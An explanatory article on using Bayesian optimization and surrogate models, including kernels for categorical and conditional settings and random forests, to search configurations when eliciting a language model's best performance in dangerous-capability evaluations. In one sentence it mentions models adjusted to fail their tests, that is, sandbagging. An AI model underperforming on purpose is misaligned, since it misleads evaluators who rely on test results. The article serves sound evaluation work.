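# Surrogate models and smoothness in searches over prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning recipes

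## Searching for a model's best performance with a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a statistical model that uses the results of past experiments to predict the results of new ones, in far less time or compute than running them would take. Bayesian optimization, the best-known way to search with a surrogate, fits the model to past trials and chooses the next trial using its predictions and the uncertainty in those predictions. Engineers have used the method since the 1960s to design systems that are slow to simulate (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*), and it spread through machine learning after researchers found it useful for tuning neural networks.

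Each experiment in this search is an expensive test of a language model. An evaluator chooses a configuration, which consists of a prompt, a scaffold (the program that runs the model as an agent, also called a harness), a set of tools and a fine-tuning recipe (a procedure for training the model further). The evaluator then runs the resulting system on a set of tasks and records the share it solves. The same model can score very differently in different configurations, and there are far too many configurations to test them all. A surrogate could identify the best of the untested ones if related configurations have similar scores in some way that a statistical model can learn.

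### Why evaluators want the best score

A developer who concludes that a model cannot help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon will usually release it with lighter safeguards. If the evaluator tested the model with a poor prompt and no tools, that conclusion may be wrong. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the institute's own practice. It lists the main techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. According to research it cites, the gains from such techniques are comparable to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. AISI's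 researchers follow a checklist that includes fixing a baseline, running a pilot study, finding and repairing egregious failures, guarding against leaks between training and test data, and reporting negative results as well as positive ones. AISI also acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A surrogate fitted to trials on last year's model may therefore be little help with this year's.

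In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how much effort the search needs. The evaluator should find the score that the model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would apply. They argue that anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, so a test of the safeguarded version does not put an upper limit on the risk. New techniques also appear after a model's release. They cite work that raised performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, also notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after their release. Trying hard to elicit a model's best performance is also a way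 to check that nobody has adjusted it to fail its tests.

There is always some further way to improve a score, and Shah and colleagues concede that this leaves "no clear boundary" to the work. They consider asking evaluators to outdo any likely attacker, but reject this as probably too conservative and leave the question open. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than Google does, so it calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for the ability to automate AI research, where Google does not expect others to try much harder than it does. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the capabilities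 of potential misusers. The evaluation group METR (2024) asked for basic fine-tuning, the best available scaffolding and tools, and ideally as much elicitation as possible, but called its guidelines informed guesses.

Under such a standard, an evaluator must still decide which configurations to try and when to stop. As AISI researchers point out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate on its own does not show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. A good surrogate model would provide some of that information.

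Cost rules out trying every configuration. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, at up to $2,829 on a frontier model before savings from caching. AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens. Smaller token budgets make trials cheaper, but they can hide the performance that the evaluator is looking for. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models larger budgets, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes more generally that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound. The example below holds the token budget fixed, so even a perfect search over its configurations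 finds only the best score at that budget.

### An example with 2,508 configurations

Suppose an evaluator has written 4 prompts and has 2 scaffolds, one that lets the model use tools and one that also makes it plan. The model can also run without a scaffold. The evaluator can choose from 8 sets of tools, 3 planning depths and 18 fine-tuning recipes, or leave the model without further fine-tuning.

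| Setting | Options | When the setting exists |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | always |
| Scaffold | 3 (none, tool-using, planning) | always |
| Tool set | 8 | with either scaffold |
| Planning depth | 3 | with the planning scaffold |
| Fine-tuning | 2 (no, yes) | always |
| Recipe | 18 | with fine-tuning |

Most of these settings are categorical variables, which are choices among options with no natural order. Recipe 7, for example, does not lie between recipes 6 and 8 in any useful sense. The exception is planning depth, which is a number. Tool set, planning depth and recipe are also conditional variables, which exist only once the evaluator has made some other choice. For example, a model with no scaffold has no planning depth.

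Because some settings apply only under certain conditions, there are fewer real configurations than combinations of values. Running without a scaffold gives 1 arrangement, the tool-using scaffold gives 8 and the planning scaffold gives 8 × 3 = 24, for a total of 33. Fine-tuning adds 19 options, which are the 18 recipes and no fine-tuning. With four prompts, that makes 4 × 33 × 19 = 2,508 real configurations. A flat table with a value for every setting in every row has 4 × 3 × 8 × 3 × 2 × 18 = 10,368 rows, many of which describe the same configuration. For example, the bare model with the first prompt and no fine-tuning fills 432 rows, which differ only in tools it cannot use, a planning depth that does not apply and recipes that were not used. A surrogate that treats these rows as different configurations has to learn from data that they are identical.

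The budget is 60 trials, or 2.4% of the real configurations. If each trial cost as much as the GAIA run above, 60 trials would cost about $170,000, and testing every configuration would cost about $7.1 million.

### The search loop

Bayesian optimization spends the 60 trials as follows.

1. The evaluator tests a first batch, say 12 configurations drawn at random from the 2,508.
2. A program fits the surrogate to all the scores so far. For every untested configuration the surrogate gives a predicted score and a standard deviation.
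3. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a single number, the value of testing that configuration next. With only 2,508 candidates a computer can work this out for all of them.
4. The evaluator tests the candidate with the highest value and adds its score to the record.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out, here 48 times. The evaluator then reports either the configuration with the best observed score or the one with the best predicted score.

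The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all configurations as jointly normal. A kernel, a function of two configurations, states how strongly their scores are expected to be correlated. Before any trial, each configuration has the same predicted score, the prior mean m, and the same signal variance s², which describes how widely true scores vary between configurations. Testing one configuration twice will not give exactly the same result, and the noise variance v covers that. After a single trial with observed score y, the prediction for another configuration, whose score has correlation ρ with the true score of the tested one, is

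predicted mean = m + [ρs² / (s² + v)] × (y − m)

predicted variance = s² − (ρs²)² / (s² + v)

Suppose the prior mean is 0.30, the signal variance is 0.04, the noise variance is 0.01, and a tested configuration scores 0.60. The score is 0.30 above the prior mean, and the formula adds a fraction of that difference to the predictions for other configurations. For a configuration whose correlation with the tested one is 0.75, the fraction is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, so the predicted mean is 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48. The variance falls from 0.04 to 0.022, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.15. At a correlation of 0.10, the fraction is only 0.08, so the predicted mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation stays at about 0.20. For the tested configuration itself, the estimate is 0.54, because some of the 0.60 was probably luck. With more trials, the calculation uses matrices instead of single numbers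 but works the same way.

The normal distribution is a convenient approximation. With a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.20, it puts about 5% of the probability on scores below zero, which cannot occur. The fit is worse on hard tasks where most scores are close to zero.

### Choosing the next trial

Expected improvement is the most common acquisition function. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Write Δ for the candidate's predicted mean minus the best result, σ for its standard deviation, and Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. Then

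expected improvement = Δ × Φ(Δ/σ) + σ × φ(Δ/σ)

Noise makes "the best result so far" ambiguous. Frazier notes that a common remedy is to use the highest predicted mean among the tested configurations, which is 0.54 here. The closely correlated candidate then has an expected improvement of 0.034 and the distant one 0.014, so the search stays near its first success for now. If further trials nearby left the close candidate's mean at 0.48 but cut its standard deviation to 0.05, its expected improvement would drop to 0.003, and the distant candidate would be the better choice.

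An older rule maximises the probability of any improvement, however small. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes expected improvement as more satisfying because it also counts the size of the gain. For example, a candidate predicted at 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a 16% chance of beating 0.54, while the distant candidate has a 14% chance. The older rule would pick the first, even though it can hardly gain anything and its expected improvement is below 0.001.

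Two other acquisition functions score a trial by the information it should give about other configurations. The knowledge gradient measures how much a trial should raise the highest predicted mean anywhere in the space, and entropy search measures how much it should narrow down where the best configuration lies. Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient can do substantially better than expected improvement when scores are very noisy. All of these rules plan only one trial ahead, even when there are 48 trials to plan. This is probably less of a danger than a surrogate with the wrong correlations. In one class of problems where researchers could compute the best long-range plan, the knowledge gradient came within 98% of it.

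### What smoothness means without a natural distance

That calculation depended on the correlations of 0.75 and 0.10, which in the standard setting come from distance. Configurations are points in a space of fewer than about 20 dimensions, and the kernel gives closer points a higher correlation. A lengthscale sets how far apart two values can be and still have related scores. This would work for planning depth, but nobody can measure the distance between a tool-using scaffold and a planning one. The kernel therefore needs another measure of similarity, for instance one based on counting the settings on which two configurations agree and learning how much weight to give each, as *CatBOX* (2025) does for experiments on catalysts.

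Smoothness in such a space means that the evaluator can write down beforehand, or learn from the trials, a kernel under which near configurations have correlated scores. "Near" means only that the kernel assigns the pair a high correlation. The evaluator can test for smoothness by comparing the scores of near and unrelated pairs. Under the kernel, the expected squared difference between two true scores is 2s²(1 − ρ), so with the numbers above, a pair at correlation 0.75 should typically differ by about 0.14 and an unrelated pair by about 0.28. If the supposedly near pairs also differ by 0.28, the scores are rugged with respect to that kernel, and the surrogate's prediction of 0.48 for the close candidate was unjustified. It should have predicted the prior, 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

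The condition "beforehand or learn from the trials" is needed because someone who already had all 2,508 scores could always construct a kernel that fits them, by calling configurations near when their scores are close. An evaluator with 60 scores has to estimate the kernel's settings from those 60. The usual method is to pick the settings that make the observed scores most probable, but Frazier cautions that this sometimes gives unreasonable values, with functions that vary far too fast or too slowly. So scores could be smooth under some kernel that nobody would find in time.

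This is a different property from continuity, which Frazier lists among the usual assumptions of the method. Continuity concerns what happens to the score as one input approaches another. Separate configurations, such as two different prompts, cannot approach each other, so every function on a finite list of them is continuous, and knowing this does not help the search. The Gaussian process formula needs only a consistent table of correlations. Even where inputs can vary continuously, a continuous function can change so quickly between the tested points that the trials give no information about its values there.

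Scores can be smooth even when choices interact, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose a recipe that teaches the model to use a command line adds 0.20 to its score with a scaffold but nothing without one. If that pattern holds across the prompts and tool sets, a kernel that compares scaffold and recipe together can learn it. Scores can also mislead a simple kernel when there are no interactions. If one prompt always scores 0.40 below another, a kernel that counts matching settings will treat two configurations that differ only in that prompt as similar, even though their scores are far apart.

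Views differ on whether a usable kernel exists for tests of language models and whether a kernel is the right tool. One view is that Gaussian processes will work once their kernels account for categorical and conditional choices. A second favours tree-based surrogates, which use decision trees or densities arranged along a tree of choices, because performance may jump from one option to the next. *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences* (2026) likewise treats rugged, discontinuous objectives as cases where Gaussian processes should do worse than trees. A third view favours turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that ordinary distances can be used. A fourth is that small changes, especially in a prompt's wording, shift performance so erratically that no surrogate can learn enough from a practical number of trials.

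## The case for Gaussian processes with kernels made for categories and conditions

A Gaussian process needs only a consistent table of correlations, so the researchers who favour it for categorical and conditional choices concentrate on getting that table right. Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* that Gaussian processes with kernels made for categories have consistently outperformed other surrogates where the searcher knows little about the space in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Modeling All Response Surfaces in One for Conditional Search Spaces* that Gaussian processes estimate uncertainty better than tree-based models and need less data. On this view, the kernel is the first thing to check when a Gaussian process predicts scores badly.

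### What goes wrong with a standard kernel

Standard kernels take numbers as inputs, so evaluators usually convert categories with one-hot coding, which gives each option a column that holds 1 if the evaluator chose it and 0 otherwise. The three scaffold options become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Many programs then search for the next trial as if these columns were continuous, and they may propose a point such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which doesn't correspond to any scaffold. The program rounds this point to the first option, which the evaluator then tests.

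Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Dealing with Categorical and Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, show that a search of this kind can get stuck. The trial reduces the uncertainty at (1, 0, 0) but may leave it high at the blend that was rounded to that point, so the program proposes the same blend again and the evaluator repeats the trial. Rounding a number such as planning depth causes the same problem. Recording the result at the blend stops the repeats, but the Gaussian process still doesn't account for the fact that all blends that round to the first option have the same score. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato therefore round inside the kernel, which gives all those blends a correlation of 1 with each other. In their tests, this found better settings than recording the result at the blend, both on artificial functions and when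 tuning a neural network and a set of decision trees.

An evaluator with 2,508 configurations can avoid the problem, because the program can choose from the full list and never has to propose a blend. The problem would return if the evaluator assembled prompts from dozens of interchangeable parts and the list became too long to go through.

A second objection to one-hot coding, from Ru, Alvi and colleagues (2020) in *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs*, is that it adds many dimensions and that standard kernels assume a smooth function between the codes, where no function exists. Doumont and colleagues prove that this matters less than it seems. The squared distance between two one-hot codes is twice the number of settings on which the configurations differ, so with one lengthscale for all columns, a common standard kernel on one-hot codes is identical to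 a kernel designed for categories. The two kernels differ when every column has its own lengthscale. The five categorical settings in the example need 35 columns, so one-hot coding would have 35 lengthscales to learn, while a kernel with one weight per setting has five weights.

### Counting the settings that match

The simplest kernel made for categories is the overlap kernel, or Hamming kernel. It sets the correlation between two configurations to the share of settings on which they agree, so two configurations that agree on four of five settings have a correlation of 0.8. The evaluator has no weights to learn.

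A kernel that adds up matches assumes that each option shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other choices are. It could learn that recipe 7 raises scores by 0.05 on average, but not that a recipe which teaches command-line use helps only with a scaffold. The kernel also gives every setting equal importance.

Wan, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Think Global and Act Local*, address both problems in a search method they call CASMOPOLITAN. Their kernel gives each setting a weight and puts the matches in an exponent. Scaled so that a configuration has a correlation of 1 with itself, it is

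correlation = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of the weights of the settings that differ)

where n is the number of categorical settings. Wan and colleagues call the weights lengthscales, but they run the opposite way from an ordinary lengthscale, since a larger weight means that a change in the setting matters more. Each mismatch multiplies the correlation by its own factor. If a different prompt multiplies it by 0.5 and a different recipe by 0.9, configurations that differ in both have a correlation of 0.45. Because the factors multiply, the kernel can also represent interactions such as the one between recipe and scaffold.

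Wan and colleagues found that the exponential kernel did better than plain overlap on most of the problems where they compared the two. The exact formula seems to matter less. Doumont and colleagues prove that the CASMOPOLITAN kernel is the same as the kernel in COMBO, which other researchers had treated as a rival method. They also tested seven kernels based on counting mismatches, keeping the rest of the search fixed, and got nearly identical results. Kernels that assume additive effects often did worse on the standard test problems but clearly better on biological data, so whether it helps to allow for interactions depends on the problem.

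### Sums, products and the price of interactions

Planning depth is a number, so its kernel has to be combined with the kernel for categories. Ru and colleagues describe the two obvious ways to do this. One is to add the kernels, so that the Gaussian process learns a single trend over depth and an offset for the categories. If going from depth 1 to depth 3 raises the score by 0.10 with one prompt, the model predicts the same gain with every prompt. It can give prompts different starting scores, but it can't represent deeper planning helping with one prompt and hurting with another.

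A product kernel can represent that difference, but learning it takes more data. If the product uses the overlap kernel, two trials that share no category have a correlation of zero, so neither helps predict the other. Trials that share only some categories can also be weakly correlated. In the example, if the evaluator randomly draws two different fine-tuned configurations that use the planning scaffold, the prompt, tool set and recipe all differ in about 62% of pairs. Those pairs match on only two of the five settings, the scaffold and the decision to fine-tune, so their correlation is at most 0.4 even if their planning depths are equal.

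Ru and colleagues combine the two in their method CoCaBO. With k₁ for the kernel on categories and k₂ for the kernel on numbers, the mixture is

k = (1 − λ)(k₁ + k₂) + λk₁k₂

This is the sum at λ = 0 and the product at λ = 1. Ru and colleagues recommend fixing λ at 0.5 or learning it from the trials. Early on, when few trials share categories, the sum still lets the model use one trial to predict another, and later the product can capture interactions. The product alone did quite well when Ru and colleagues tested four configurations at a time on problems with few options per category, where many trials shared categories.

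They also tested prediction separately from search, by fitting the CoCaBO kernel and a one-hot kernel to 250 random points and computing the log-likelihood of 100 further points under each. On a function with three categorical inputs, the log-likelihood was 167 for CoCaBO and −81 for one-hot coding. On another function with two categorical inputs, one-hot coding was slightly better, with −60 against −69 for CoCaBO. CoCaBO's advantage mostly appeared with more categorical inputs. The 250 points used for fitting are also four times the budget of the evaluator in the example.

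### Searching close to the best configuration

In a very large space, most configurations are far from every trial, so the model stays uncertain about them and the acquisition function can use up the budget on exploration. CASMOPOLITAN considers only configurations that differ from the best one so far in at most a certain number of settings. This limit rises after a run of improvements and falls after a run of trials without improvement. When it reaches its minimum, the search starts again elsewhere. CASMOPOLITAN picks the new starting point using a second Gaussian process, fitted to the best results of the earlier local searches.

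Counting planning depth as one more choice, a fine-tuned configuration with the planning scaffold is a single change away from 32 other real configurations: 3 with another prompt, 7 with another tool set, 2 with another depth, 17 with another recipe, 2 with another scaffold option and 1 without fine-tuning. A local search could test all of them with about half the budget.

The region helped Wan and colleagues most on their largest problems, which had 80 and 200 settings. On a problem with 25 settings, adding the region to the same kernel gave a small but statistically significant gain. The evaluator has only six settings, so a good kernel will probably help more than the region.

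Wan and colleagues left conditional spaces to future work. In these spaces, the size of a change is ambiguous. For example, removing the planning scaffold also removes the tool set and the planning depth. In a flat table, this can count as one change or three, depending on what the evaluator writes in the unused columns.

### Settings that exist only sometimes

The crudest option is to ignore the conditions and keep the flat table, with arbitrary values in the unused columns. The bare model uses no tools, so its score is the same, apart from noise, whichever tool set its row lists. Fitting a kernel to these rows will therefore lead it to underestimate how much the choice of tool set matters in configurations that do use tools.

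Swersky, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Raiders of the Lost Architecture*, measured how much ignoring the conditions worsens a Gaussian process's predictions. They collected results from ten searches over neural networks with different numbers of layers, where the settings for layer 3 have no effect in a network with two layers. A Gaussian process with random values in the unused columns had a normalised squared error of 0.481 on held-out results. A kernel that accounted for the conditions reduced the error to 0.421.

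Filling each unused column with a fixed default removes the duplicates, so each real configuration has one row. But the kernel treats the default as a real choice. If the evaluator writes "tool set 1" for the bare model, the kernel counts the bare model as matching every configuration that uses tool set 1 and as differing from those that use tool sets 2 to 8.

Hutter and Osborne (2013), in *A Kernel for Hierarchical Parameter Spaces*, avoid choosing a default by giving "unused" a place of its own. For a numerical setting, they put the values along an arc of a circle and the unused state at the centre, so that every value is equally far from it. For a categorical setting, they place the options at equal distances from the unused state and from each other. The distance between two configurations in that setting then follows three rules:

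- If neither configuration uses the setting, the distance is zero.
- If only one uses it, the distance is a constant.
- If both use it, the distance depends on the two values.

A parameter ρ controls how far apart two values can be, relative to the distance between a value and the unused state. Hutter and Osborne also give less weight to differences lower in the hierarchy, so planning depth counts for less than the choice of scaffold above it. Swersky and colleagues dropped that restriction and named the result the Arc kernel, which reduced the error to 0.421 in their test.

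### The same prediction with and without a default

Suppose the evaluator wants to predict the score of the bare model with prompt 1 and recipe 7. The only trial so far used the planning scaffold with the same prompt and recipe, and scored 0.60. Suppose changing the scaffold multiplies the correlation by 0.82, changing the tool set multiplies it by 0.37, and moving from one end of the planning-depth range to the other multiplies it by 0.82. The evaluator has entered tool set 1 and depth 1 as defaults for the bare model.

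If the tested configuration used tool set 1 at depth 1, only the scaffold differs and the correlation is 0.82. If it used tool set 5 at depth 3, all three settings differ and the correlation is 0.82 × 0.37 × 0.82 = 0.25.

Under an Arc-type kernel, the correlation doesn't depend on which tool set and depth were tested. With ρ = 1 for the tool set, the squared distance from any tool set to the unused state is half the squared distance between two tool sets. Because the kernel puts squared distance in an exponent, the tool-set factor is the square root of 0.37, or 0.61. With ρ = 1/3 for planning depth, the unused state is as far from any depth as the two ends of the range are from each other, and the depth factor is 0.82. The correlation is 0.82 × 0.61 × 0.82 = 0.41 in both cases.

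With the prior mean and variances from the earlier example, the predictions for the bare model are:

| Tested planning configuration | Unused settings | Correlation | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool set 1, depth 1 | default filling | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Tool set 5, depth 3 | default filling | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.019 |
| Either | Arc-type kernel | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.024 |

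Under default filling, the expected improvement nearly doubles when the tested tools and depth happen to be the defaults, so an evaluator who numbered the tool sets differently might run a different trial next. The Arc kernel removes this dependence on the defaults, but it assumes that having no tools is equally unlike every tool set. If tool set 1 contained only a calculator and the tasks needed no arithmetic, the bare model would resemble tool set 1, and the default would have been a good guess.

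### Zaefferer and Horn's comparison

*A First Analysis of Kernels for Kriging-based Optimization in Hierarchical Search Spaces* (Zaefferer and Horn, 2018) tested when each assumption helps. It used 40 versions of a function of two numbers in which the second number affects the result only when the first exceeds a threshold. In half of them, some value of the second number gave exactly the same result as leaving it unused, so a good default existed. In the other half, crossing the threshold added a jump in the result that no default could reproduce.

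They compared the Arc kernel with a standard kernel that ignores the condition and with a new "imputation" kernel, which learns the best default from the data instead of fixing it in advance. They also tried a mixture of the Arc and imputation kernels, a simplified Arc kernel, and a corrected version of the simplified one. They gave each kernel 10 random points to learn from when measuring its predictions, and 10 evaluations when using it to search. They repeated everything 100 times.

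The standard kernel predicted worse than most of the others in almost every version and had the worst search results overall. The imputation kernel gave the best search results where a good default existed. Where none existed, the imputation kernel's predictions were usually among the worst, while the Arc kernel's were close to the best. The mixture predicted well in all versions, and its search results were usually in the second-best group. Zaefferer and Horn advise building the conditions into the kernel. They recommend the imputation kernel if a good default is known to exist, the Arc kernel if none exists, and the mixture when in doubt.

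The standard kernel was in the worst group except in versions where the best point lay well away from the jump. Zaefferer and Horn suggest that, in those versions, smoothing over the jump also smoothed away a misleading local optimum beside it. The simplified Arc kernel can produce an inconsistent table of correlations, yet it mostly did as well as the original, so guaranteed consistency may matter less here than the three rules about distance.

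Zaefferer and Horn warn that the function was simple. It had two numerical inputs, one condition and no noise, whereas the evaluator has conditional choices among 8 tool sets and 18 recipes and a noisy score. They also did not test a default fixed in advance, which many evaluators would use. The comparison supports including the conditions in the kernel, but it does not show which kernel suits an evaluation of a language model.

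### Later kernels and separate models for each branch

Horn, Zaefferer and colleagues introduced another kernel for conditional settings, the wedge kernel, in *Surrogates for hierarchical search spaces* (2019). They compared it with the existing ones on different versions of an artificial function. They grouped these versions into clusters and ranked the kernels within each cluster, because one overall ranking can hide cases where the order changes.

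The three distance rules are still in use. *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization* (2026) applies them, assigning a constant distance to each setting that only one of two designs includes. The software package SMT 2.0 uses a similar distance in standard kernels, and *Hierarchical Bayesian optimization of an aircraft-based multi-agent system-of-systems* (2026) recommends it because engineers no longer have to handle conditional variables by hand. *A distance for mixed-variable and hierarchical domains with meta variables* (2024) extends the idea to a broad class of conditional spaces, but its rules did not yet cover incompatible choices, such as a tool set that does not run under a particular scaffold.

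Another approach is to fit a separate Gaussian process to each branch of the tree of choices. This removes the need to compare configurations with different settings, but each process can't use data from the other branches. Swersky and colleagues call the approach "wasteful" if the branches have anything in common, and in their test it had an error of 0.546, worse than ignoring the conditions.

In the example, the three scaffold options and the decision to fine-tune create six branches. The smallest, the bare model without fine-tuning, has 4 configurations, and the largest, the planning scaffold with fine-tuning, has 1,728. A random sample of 60 configurations would include about 41 from the largest branch and probably none from the smallest. *Surrogate-based optimization of system architectures subject to hidden constraints* (2025) handles this imbalance by grouping designs by the settings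 they use and sampling from each group. It also reports better results as the search makes more use of the conditions, which is some evidence from outside artificial functions for building kernels that account for them.

The Add-Tree kernel, from *Additive Tree-Structured Covariance Function for Conditional Parameter Spaces in Bayesian Optimization* (2020), puts a kernel on each node of the tree and adds them up, so two branches share information through the nodes they have in common. Li and colleagues object that this kernel ignores similarities between settings on different branches. If the tool set under the tool-using scaffold and the tool set under the planning scaffold are separate nodes, the evaluator has to learn twice which tools are useful.

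Li and colleagues' own solution describes each setting by its identity, its value and the choice above it in the tree. A neural network, with the same attention mechanism that language models use, turns the settings into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a single Gaussian process uses those numbers for all branches. The researchers report more efficient searches on several tuning tasks. But the network has many weights to learn, and the 60 scores from a first search may not be enough. They also tested the method with extensive data from earlier searches, which an evaluator would have only after recording many evaluations.

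### Objections and replies

The experiments behind these kernels mostly involved artificial functions or the tuning of image classifiers and other small models. None varied a language model's prompt or scaffold, so the replies to the objections below rely on analogy.

Even a modest kernel has many parameters to estimate from a few trials. An Arc-type kernel for the example needs six weights, a value of ρ for each of the three conditional settings, a prior mean, a signal variance and a noise variance. That is 12 parameters to estimate from the 12 scores in the first batch. The usual remedy is to average the predictions over many plausible parameter values instead of using only the best fit, as both Swersky and colleagues and Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato do. The Arc kernel has two parameters for each setting, and Swersky and colleagues used it on networks with up to 23 settings. Within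 about 40 trials, their search still reached good networks faster than a search with a standard Gaussian process, or found better ones. This is encouraging for search, but it does not show that the individual predictions were accurate.

An overlap kernel also treats any two different prompts as equally different. A prompt with one comma removed is as far from the original as a prompt in another language, and a fifth prompt added halfway through the search would have the same predicted score as any other untried prompt if the other settings were the same. Doumont and colleagues consider equal distances reasonable when nothing is known about the options, but accept that other methods may be better when something is known. One alternative is to learn a separate correlation for each pair of options. The SMT package offers five ways to build correlations between categories, according to its guide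 *Mixed Integer and hierarchical Surrogates*. Four prompts have only 6 pairs, but 18 recipes have 153, far too many to learn separately from 60 trials. For options with a natural order, Wan and colleagues suggest replacing the match-or-mismatch test with a distance chosen for the problem. For prompts, that distance could come from text embeddings.

A harder problem is that these kernels usually measure similarity the same way across the whole space. Suppose recipe 7 breaks the model's tool-call format, so that every configuration with recipe 7 and a scaffold scores zero, while the other 17 recipes differ little. The kernel has a single weight for recipe. Raising that weight accounts for the zeros but makes the other recipes look less alike than they are, so the search needs more trials to compare them. The Arc kernel can represent a jump where a known condition switches a setting on, but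 nobody specified the condition behind this jump in advance.

CASMOPOLITAN's local region partly addresses this, because the kernel only has to fit the configurations near the current best. A learned transformation like the one Li and colleagues use could in principle stretch the space around recipe 7, given enough data. Swersky and colleagues concede that tree-based models can be the better choice when there are many data points, many dimensions, noise that is not normal, or a function that behaves differently in different regions. An evaluator with 60 trials and six settings has neither many data points nor many dimensions, but pass rates close to zero would make the noise non-normal, and recipes that fail only with a scaffold would make the function behave differently in different regions.

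## The case for tree-based surrogates

A decision tree needs only two splits to describe recipe 7, which breaks the model's tool calls. The first split separates recipe 7 from the other recipes, and the second separates its trials with a scaffold from those without one. This leaves three groups, called leaves, each with its own predicted score. The other 17 recipes share one leaf, so a trial of any of them helps predict the rest. A kernel with a single weight for recipe can't group those 17 together while keeping recipe 7 separate.

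Researchers who favour trees expect many abrupt jumps in performance when most settings are categorical and some exist only if another setting has a particular value. *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017) summarises earlier comparisons of models that predict how well an algorithm will perform. Gaussian processes did best with at most 10 continuous settings and at most 20,000 results. Random forests, which average many trees, did best with more data, or when the search space was large or mixed categorical and numerical settings. An evaluator with 60 results and six mostly categorical settings has a small enough dataset for Gaussian processes, but the type of settings on which random forests did best.

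### How a random forest predicts a score

SMAC, a popular search program, usually uses a random forest as its surrogate. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) describes how each tree is built. At each step, the program tries different ways of splitting the trials in two by a single setting, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared difference between each score and its group's mean.

Suppose 20 trials have a mean score of 0.38. The 12 with a scaffold average 0.50 and the 8 without one average 0.20, so splitting the trials by scaffold lowers the sum of squared differences between each score and its group's mean by 0.43. Ten trials with one prompt average 0.40 and ten with another average 0.36, so splitting by prompt lowers the sum by less than 0.01. The tree therefore splits on scaffold, and the program repeats the procedure within each group. A leaf predicts the mean score of the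 trials in it.

A categorical split can send any set of options one way and the rest the other. There are 131,071 ways to divide 18 recipes in two, but the program only has to sort them by mean score and check the 17 cuts in that order. With 60 trials, each recipe has only about three, which also differ in their prompts, scaffolds and tools, so a split may only separate lucky recipes from unlucky ones. The forest reduces this problem by giving each tree a random sample of the trials, drawn with replacement, and a random subset of settings to consider at each split. Chance patterns then differ between trees and partly cancel in the average.

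*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) explains that SMAC handles conditional settings by filling each unused one with a default value, as in the flat table. Once a tree has separated the bare model from the scaffolds, all the bare trials have the same entry for tool set, so the tree can't split them by tools they never used. The default can still mislead a tree that splits on tool set first. If the default is tool set 1, the tree groups the bare trials with the trials that used tool set 1. A later split on scaffold can separate them, given enough trials.

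### Disagreement between trees as uncertainty

Expected improvement requires a standard deviation as well as a prediction, and a single tree gives only the prediction. SMAC uses the mean and variance of the predictions across many trees and treats the score as normally distributed. Suppose five trees predict 0.50 for a configuration and five predict 0.30, while the best score so far is 0.60. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the configuration has a 2% chance of beating 0.60 and an expected improvement just under 0.001. The 2% comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution, since no tree predicts more than 0.50. If all ten trees predicted 0.40, the expected improvement would be zero.

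*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* also adds the average variance of the scores within leaves to the variance between trees. This accounts for some of the noise in the trials, but it can't fully make up for trials that nobody ran.

*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) separates the variability due to a forest's own random choices from the variability due to drawing a new set of data. Differences among trees trained on the same 60 trials mainly reflect the random choices. If none of those trials used tool set 8, the trees may still predict similar scores for it, because they group it with other tool sets. A Gaussian process with a weight for tool set would give that prediction more uncertainty.

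Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato make a similar criticism, calling the forest's predictive distribution "not very good" because it relies on the random samples and splits. They say their experiments confirm this because searches with Gaussian processes tended to beat SMAC. But a search can do badly for other reasons, so a direct test would check how often the true score falls inside the forest's predicted range.

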